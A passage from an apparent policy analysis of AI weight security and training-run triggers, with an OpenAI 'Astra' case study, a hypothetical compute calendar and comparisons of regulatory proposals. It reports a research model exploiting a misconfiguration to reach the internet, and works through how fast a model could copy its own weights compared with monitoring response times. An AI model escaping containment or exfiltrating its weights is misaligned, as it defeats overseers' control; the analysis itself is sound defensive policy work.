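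OpenAI then restarted its largest run three weeks after the finding. Three weeks is too short to build a new security level from scratch. OpenAI could restart that soon because it already had the High controls, had begun strengthening its research systems after the July break-in, and could pause whatever didn't meet the new requirements. A pause limits how many new checkpoints the company saves under weaker security, but it doesn't protect existing ones, which the company still has to secure or delete.

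OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimated that monitoring alone required extra compute equal to about 20% of that used for the inference it monitored. A company that prepares the controls a model generation early still has to pay for them, but it can do more of the work without stopping its researchers.

### Protecting the weights and containing the model

Most of what OpenAI announced was meant to stop Astra from doing damage, not to stop someone from taking it. Some measures help with both:

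| Measure | Main purpose | Effect on theft by people |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger weight protections and encryption | Prevent theft | Direct, though weights must be decrypted to run |
| Isolated environments for code that models write | Contain the model | Harder to reach other systems from a compromised job |
| Blocking risky jobs from the internet | Contain the model | Harder to send the weights out |
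| Fewer standing privileges and shared services | Secure the research systems | Fewer accounts and services that an intruder can exploit |
| Monitoring Astra's reasoning and actions | Contain the model | Little, unless the thief works through the model |
| Training Astra to refuse harmful requests and respect limits | Prevent misuse and contain the model | None once the thief has the weights |

OpenAI listed weight protection on 7 August as one item among many and gave no details. Its updates of 18 August and 1 September did not mention weights. In the September update, OpenAI named two ways that Astra could cause severe cyber harm, through malicious users or through its own unauthorised actions. A thief who runs a stolen copy is a malicious user, but most of the safeguards in that update can't stop them. For example, Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks,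 compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but someone with the weights could train it to stop refusing.

Containment matters more for weight security when the model is itself a skilled hacker, because it could try to copy its own weights. Over an unrestricted connection of 10 gigabits a second, a two-terabyte file takes

(2 × 10<sup>12</sup> × 8) / 10<sup>10</sup> = 1,600 seconds,

or about 27 minutes. In August, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting something suspicious, and staff then had up to 30 more minutes to decide whether it was a false alarm. The whole model could be gone by then. At one megabyte a second, less than 0.2% of it would leave in that hour. Monitoring at that speed can protect weights only if something else blocks or slows the connection.

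### The order to halt

OpenAI restarted its largest run four days before it classified Astra as Critical, although its framework required a halt at that level until it had specified suitable standards. Whether it followed the rule depends on when the rule began to apply. If the rule applied only once OpenAI confirmed the Critical designation, the company already had new requirements in place by then. If it applied as soon as OpenAI could not rule out that level, as in Anthropic's policy, the company should have halted Astra's development on 7 August until it had specified those standards, but it halted only the work that fell short of its stricter controls.

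OpenAI said its safeguards reduced the risk enough for release. But its August and September posts describe individual controls without defining a Critical standard for weight security, for example by specifying which attackers the controls should stop. So outsiders couldn't check whether OpenAI had met the condition for continuing.

On 18 August, 11 days after the finding, OpenAI also announced that it would change the framework. This differs from Anthropic's amendment because OpenAI said it wanted to extend its safeguards across training and now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour. The revision could make the rules stricter, but OpenAI was deciding what Critical security meant while it had a Critical model to release, when the pressure to settle for its existing controls would be greatest.

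### Reviews at each stage

OpenAI had designed its August isolation controls so that one compromised job or service would not by itself give a model unauthorised access to the internet. The controls failed on 20 September, when a research model in training exploited a misconfiguration in the system that looks up internet addresses and gained limited internet access. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report, says that OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

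In November, OpenAI described the controls that now accompany its safety reviews at each stage. During research, several layers of isolation keep models off the live internet, and a central control can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, reports that work also stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. The automatic stop removes much of the delay in the August procedure, at least when monitoring detects the problem.

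The risk changes once employees start using the model, because they can connect it to the wider internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and internal systems. OpenAI then relies more on the model's alignment and on real-time monitoring, particularly for attempts to bypass restrictions or send sensitive data to unauthorised places. This monitoring could catch a model leaking its own weights.

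OpenAI has also begun letting outsiders examine its work during training. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, made under pressure after the summer's incidents. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, while Goodfire will analyse models as they train. None of the four assignments ITPro describes covers whether someone could steal the weights. Depending on their work, the evaluators may get access to checkpoints, source code and training data, so OpenAI's weight security will have to cover them too.

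## One training run under all four triggers

The triggers in those cases all depended on capability, and the companies haven't published enough about Claude Opus 4 or Astra for outsiders to work out when the other kinds would have fired. To compare all four, suppose a developer plans to use 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP at a constant rate over 100 days, with 80 days of pre-training followed by 20 of reinforcement learning. Its last model was trained with 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and is the largest and most capable model so far. The new training method is three times as efficient as the old one. The best open-weight model is as capable as a model trained with 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP using the old method.

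### The calendar

The run adds 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> raw FLOP a day. Multiplying by the efficiency gain turns this into 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> effective FLOP a day, so the new model matches the last one after

10<sup>26</sup> / (9 × 10<sup>24</sup>) ≈ 11 days.

The same division gives the other compute dates, rounded to the nearest day. The developer also starts a three-week capability test on day 44 and a 30-day test after reinforcement learning.

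| Day | Event | Raw FLOP | Effective FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Passes the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 1.0 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 3.0 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| 6 | Matches the best open-weight model | 1.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 5.0 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| 11 | Matches the developer's last model | 3.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 1.0 × 10<sup>26</sup> |
| 33 | Passes the US states' threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | 1.0 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 3.0 × 10<sup>26</sup> |
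| 44 | Reaches 4x the last model's effective compute; test begins | 1.3 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 4.0 × 10<sup>26</sup> |
| 65 | Test results arrive | 2.0 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 5.9 × 10<sup>26</sup> |
| 67 | Reaches 6x | 2.0 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 6.0 × 10<sup>26</sup> |
| 100 | Run ends; full test begins | 3.0 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 9.0 × 10<sup>26</sup>, if reinforcement learning counts equally |
| 130 | Full test results arrive | | |

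None of these dates leaves time to build SL3, which takes six to twelve months. To have it by day 11, the developer would have to start roughly five and a half to eleven and a half months before the run. At that point it would have only the planned compute total, an estimate of the efficiency gain and a forecast of the model's capabilities. Once the run is under way, the developer can respond to a trigger only by activating controls it has already built or by stopping the run.

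The pause rule in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) would have applied on day 11 if the last model needed ASL-3 security that wasn't ready, because the policy treated a new model as comparable once it reached 1x the last model's effective compute. Training could resume once the security was in place, even if the safeguards against misuse by customers were not.

### The test on day 44

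Suppose the last model scored just below a warning level, and the developer uses the 6x buffer from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 1.0* (2023). The new model reaches the feared level on day 67, two days after the test results arrive. A test that took a full month would end on day 74, when the model would already be at 6.7x.

The 2023 policy allowed for shorter intervals at higher safety levels, such as a test at every doubling of effective compute, which would add a test on day 22. The policy also suggested starting with a simple multiple-choice test. A quick test on day 22 would take few resources and, if the results were concerning, would leave more than six weeks before day 67.

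The developer also has to notice that the model has crossed the 4x mark on day 44. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* criticises the 2024 version of Anthropic's policy for promising only to check for this "routinely". If the developer checked every 30 days, it would discover the crossing on day 60 and have its test results on day 81, two weeks after the model passed 6x.

### Why an unfinished checkpoint may fall short

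The calendar treats a checkpoint as equal to a finished model with the same effective compute, which probably overrates the checkpoint. On day 11, the new model has seen only about 14% of its pre-training text. The best possible model from that much compute would be a smaller network trained on more text per parameter. Developers also usually shrink the weight updates gradually towards the end of pre-training, which lowers the loss further, and an early checkpoint hasn't reached that stage.

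An early checkpoint also lacks the later fine-tuning stages, so Anthropic promised in 2023 to fine-tune checkpoints before testing them. It thought it might also have to adjust the difficulty of the tasks and, at higher safety levels, give each checkpoint the full fine-tuning.

If an early checkpoint performs as if it had only half its calculated effective compute, the new model matches the last one on day 22 instead of day 11. A developer deciding whether to pause might reasonably use the later date. The earlier date is safer for protecting against theft, because a thief can finish the small adjustments and the fine-tuning for much less than the run has cost so far.

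### Changing one input at a time

The next table shows what happens if the efficiency gain is half or twice the developer's estimate, if most of the compute goes into reinforcement learning that the rules don't count, or if another company releases a better open-weight model.

| Change | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | Open-weight baseline | Last model | 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | 4x | 6x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
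| None | Day 3 | Day 6 | Day 11 | Day 33 | Day 44 | Day 67 |
| Efficiency gain of 1.5x | Day 3 | Day 11 | Day 22 | Day 33 | Day 89 | Never |
| Efficiency gain of 6x | Day 3 | Day 3 | Day 6 | Day 33 | Day 22 | Day 33 |
| Pre-training stops on day 30 and reinforcement learning doesn't count | Day 3 | Day 6 | Day 11 | Never | Never | Never |
| Better open-weight model released on day 10 | Day 3 | Day 6, then day 22 | Day 11 | Day 33 | Day 44 | Day 67 |

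Changing the efficiency gain moves every date except the two for raw compute. With a gain of 6x, the model reaches the feared level just as it passes 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, so a developer whose only trigger was that total would get no warning. With a gain of 1.5x, the mark for the capability test comes on day 89, during reinforcement learning, when loss on ordinary text may no longer show how fast the model is improving.

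Leaving reinforcement learning out of the count doesn't matter under the original plan, because the model passes 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP during pre-training. But if the developer stops pre-training on day 30 and spends the other 70 days on reinforcement learning, the counted total stays at 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Effective compute based on loss stops at 2.7x, so the developer never runs the test planned for 4x. The developer has used just as much compute and may have a more capable model, but won't find out until the full test after the run.

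The open-weight release in the last row is equivalent to 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP of the old method. An exemption that compares checkpoints one by one would end on day 6, start again on day 10 and end again on day 22. No security team could sensibly switch controls on and off that often. Comparing the planned final model with the new release avoids this, because the final model's 9 × 10<sup>26</sup> effective FLOP would still be well above the release's.

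Using more compute to generate answers wouldn't change any of the trigger dates. Only the capability tests could detect the difference, if the testers let the model use as much compute as a thief could.

A rival's training run would move a threshold tied to the largest run. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* compares thresholds set 0.5, 1 and 1.5 orders of magnitude below the largest model. These would cover a median of about 7, 15 and 21 to 22 models a year. In this example, the new model would cross them on days 11, 3 and 1. If a rival finished a run of 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP before this one began, the new model would instead cross them on days 53, 17 and 5.

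### The four triggers side by side

| Trigger | Measurability | Gameability | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw compute | The developer knows the planned total before the run. Outsiders mostly rely on its figures. | A developer can shift work into distillation, reward models or anything else the rule leaves out. | Weaker since reasoning training. GPT-5 was better than GPT-4.5 at many tasks and very likely used less compute. A high total is better evidence of danger than a low total is of safety. |
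| Effective compute | Before a run, the developer has to extrapolate from small trials. Small errors in loss become large errors in compute. | A developer can adopt a new reference method and restart the count. Outsiders can rarely check. | Captures better pre-training methods. Misses reinforcement learning and tools if the measure is loss. |
| Distance from the frontier | Easy against the developer's own last model or a downloadable one. Nearly impossible against rivals' unreleased models. | Vague words such as "significantly", or a baseline that moves up with each small step. | Shows a model's rank, not its danger. An overtaken model can still help make a weapon. |
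| Capability | Full results come after the weights exist. Forecasts for single tasks have missed by 18 percentage points on average. | Weak elicitation, models that recognise tests, and companies that judge their own results. | Closest to the danger, but models now pass many of the tests while it is still unclear whether the danger is real. |

In a similar comparison in 2024, Heim and Koessler rated training compute high for ease of measurement and difficulty of circumvention, but only medium for correlation with risk. They rated effective compute and capability evaluations medium to high for correlation with risk and medium for ease of measurement, and a developer can't measure either before a run. They recommended that regulators not use effective compute for now, although they thought it suited companies' internal decisions. Their high rating for difficulty of circumvention now looks too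 generous. They assumed that a developer could reduce training compute only by accepting a weaker model, but the run that stops pre-training on day 30 shows how a developer could report less compute without weakening the model.

### Combining the triggers

Heim and Koessler recommend attaching cheap, less definitive requirements to crude measurements and costlier requirements to better measurements. They point to US environmental regulators, who first check whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set value and do a full risk assessment only if it does. Weight security doesn't fit this pattern well, because the costly requirement has to come first, while the developer has only crude measurements. Heim and Koessler allow for this by making an exception for precautions that a company can later drop.

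A developer could combine the triggers for the hypothetical run. About a year before training, it adds up the planned compute, including the most reinforcement learning it might do. The total is above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, so the run needs a forecast. A run below that threshold would need one only if it had some other warning sign, such as training mainly on biological data or distillation from a dangerous teacher model. The low threshold adds little work because it requires only analysis at this point.

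The forecast sets the starting level of protection. Suppose the last model scored 30% on a weapons-related test with a warning level of 50%, and the developer expects the new one to score 45%. Adding the typical forecast error of 18 points gives 63%, which is above the warning level, so the developer starts building SL3 and has it ready before the first checkpoint worth stealing. If SL3 can't be ready in time, the developer postpones the run. The new model's 9x lead in effective compute is another reason for caution, since no earlier test covers a model that far ahead.

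During the run, tests can raise the security level but not lower it, because a low score may only mean that the checkpoint is unfinished. The developer runs a quick test on day 22 and starts the three-week test on day 44, each time after fine-tuning a copy of the current checkpoint. If the results on day 65 suggest that the model could replace a leading weapons specialist, SL3 is no longer enough, and the developer adds SL4 controls or pauses the run until it has them.

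The parts of this scheme fail in different cases. In the run that stops pre-training early, a forecast based on the whole plan would still lead to strong protection, even though the run never triggers the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold. If the forecast is too low, the tests may correct it. The scheme fails if every measurement is too low, which could happen with a new training method that nobody has tried at full scale.

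### A rule for lowering protection

In the hypothetical run, the developer could sensibly relax security on day 130 at the earliest, after testing the finished model. It should test each dangerous field separately on a version fine-tuned to stop refusing, and require scores far enough below the warning levels to allow for later improvements. An outside reviewer could check whether the developer elicited the model's capabilities the way a thief would.

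The law already has room for such a rule. The EU makes an exception for models that exceed the threshold but pose no systemic risk, and Heim and Koessler read this exception as allowing a developer to drop precautionary security. They also argue that regulators could raise a compute threshold as they learn more about which models are dangerous, or as society gets better at defending itself. Either development would also be a reason to relax protection for an existing model. The release of an equally capable open-weight model could be another reason, under the conditions described earlier, but a rival's better closed model would not be.

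The decision should cover all the run's checkpoints. A developer that relaxes protection for the final model but forgets a checkpoint with different abilities leaves that checkpoint exposed. A sensible approach would be to drop the controls that slow research most and keep the less burdensome ones, such as access logs and a second person's approval, along with protection against tampering. The developer should then test again after about six months, because better elicitation may have made the same weights more dangerous.

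### Starting high or starting low

Alternatively, a developer can start with ordinary security and strengthen it when evidence of danger appears. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer that promises to harden its weight security "if and when" it observes evidence that its models are proficient in the threats it tracks. It gave that developer's framework no credit for quantitative security thresholds.

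In the hypothetical run, a developer with this policy would start building SL3 on day 65 and finish between day 245 and day 430. By then, checkpoints at least as good as its last model would have spent about 8 to 14 months under ordinary security. Even if the developer had a secure facility ready and moved the weights on day 65, a thief on day 60 could have copied a checkpoint with 5.4 times the last model's effective compute.

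Starting high avoids this, but every false alarm slows research. If the controls slow work by 10% until day 130, the developer loses the equivalent of 13 days. Suppose each day is worth $10 million, there is a 20% chance that the model needs the protection, and the controls reduce the chance of theft by 2 percentage points. Leaving out the cost of building the controls, starting high is worthwhile if the average harm from a theft of a dangerous model exceeds

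$130 million / (0.20 × 0.02) = $32.5 billion.

In 2023, Anthropic described catastrophic risks as involving thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If a catastrophe cost $300 billion, starting high would be worth the cost if at least one theft in nine led to a catastrophe. If the chance that the model needs protection is 50% instead of 20%, one theft in 23 would be enough. These inputs are invented, and real ones would be disputed, but the calculation shows why a developer shouldn't start high for every run. Starting high makes the most sense when compute and the forecast both suggest danger, or when the controls already exist and cost little to activate.

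The choice also changes a company's incentives. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic rewrote its policy partly because declaring that a model had reached a higher threshold would have triggered very costly safeguards or a pause, which gave the company an incentive not to declare it. If the controls are already active, the company has much less to lose by admitting that a model is dangerous, but it has an incentive to declare the model safe so that it can relax them. This incentive is easier to manage because the weights stay protected while someone checks the claim.

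A developer that starts high may never get the evidence it needs to relax protection, a weakness the arithmetic leaves out. Heim and Koessler note that it is hard to prove that a model lacks an ability. For example, the laboratory trial of mid-2025 models didn't settle whether Claude Opus 4 needed its ASL-3 protections. The developer should expect to keep the protection for much of the model's useful life and budget for that.

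### Published proposals for layers

Several published proposals, including the one by Koessler and colleagues, use compute in the same way as the scheme above. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) concludes that compute should never be the only criterion and is best used, if at all, as a cheap first screen. One of its objections is that different types of model use vastly different amounts of compute. Another is that compute doesn't reflect how people distribute and use a model, but this matters less for weight security, since a thief can misuse a model that its owner never distributed. The report also finds evaluation-based thresholds promising but questions which evaluations can be trusted.

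*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes using a compute threshold to flag training runs for an audit or risk assessment before they start, which is when a weight-security decision has to be made. To encourage companies to take part, it suggests limiting access to the latest AI chips to those that join. Anthropic now says it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds, with less demanding safeguards, below its threshold for automated AI research, but it hasn't specified any.

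*IAPS's Responsible Scaling* tentatively suggests that a company set its ASL-3 risk threshold 100 times lower than its ASL-4 threshold, with risk measured before any safeguards. If ASL-4 began at a yearly risk of one in 10,000, ASL-3 would begin at one in a million. The gap would give a company time to prepare between the two levels, but only if it could estimate such small risks, which current methods can't do reliably.

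Proposals for international agreements use two tiers of compute, one above which a run needs a licence or monitoring and one above which it is prohibited. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which specify thresholds. They would treat the hypothetical run very differently:

| Proposal | Licence or monitoring above | Prohibited above | Outcome for the run |
|---|---|---|---|
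| Scher | 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Over the limit after eight hours |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | None | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | Over the limit on day 3 |
| Miotti | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP | Total allowed with oversight, but too fast |
| Aguirre | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP | Allowed with oversight |

The third and fourth proposals also limit computing speed. The run performs 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP a day, or about 3.5 × 10<sup>19</sup> a second, which exceeds Miotti's limit of 10<sup>19</sup> but not Aguirre's limit of 10<sup>20</sup>. A speed limit helps weight security by restricting how far a model can advance during a test. At a third of the speed, effective compute would grow from 4x to only about 4.6x during the example's three-week test.

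These tiers determine whether a run may take place, but a security rule could use the same structure. For example, a developer might have to write a forecast above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and would need SL3 before training above a much higher total, regardless of the forecast. Heim and Koessler generally oppose letting compute alone determine safeguards, but make an exception for thresholds high enough to affect only a few well-resourced companies. In 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, whose members would have to follow such a rule, listed how to use different thresholds together as an open question.
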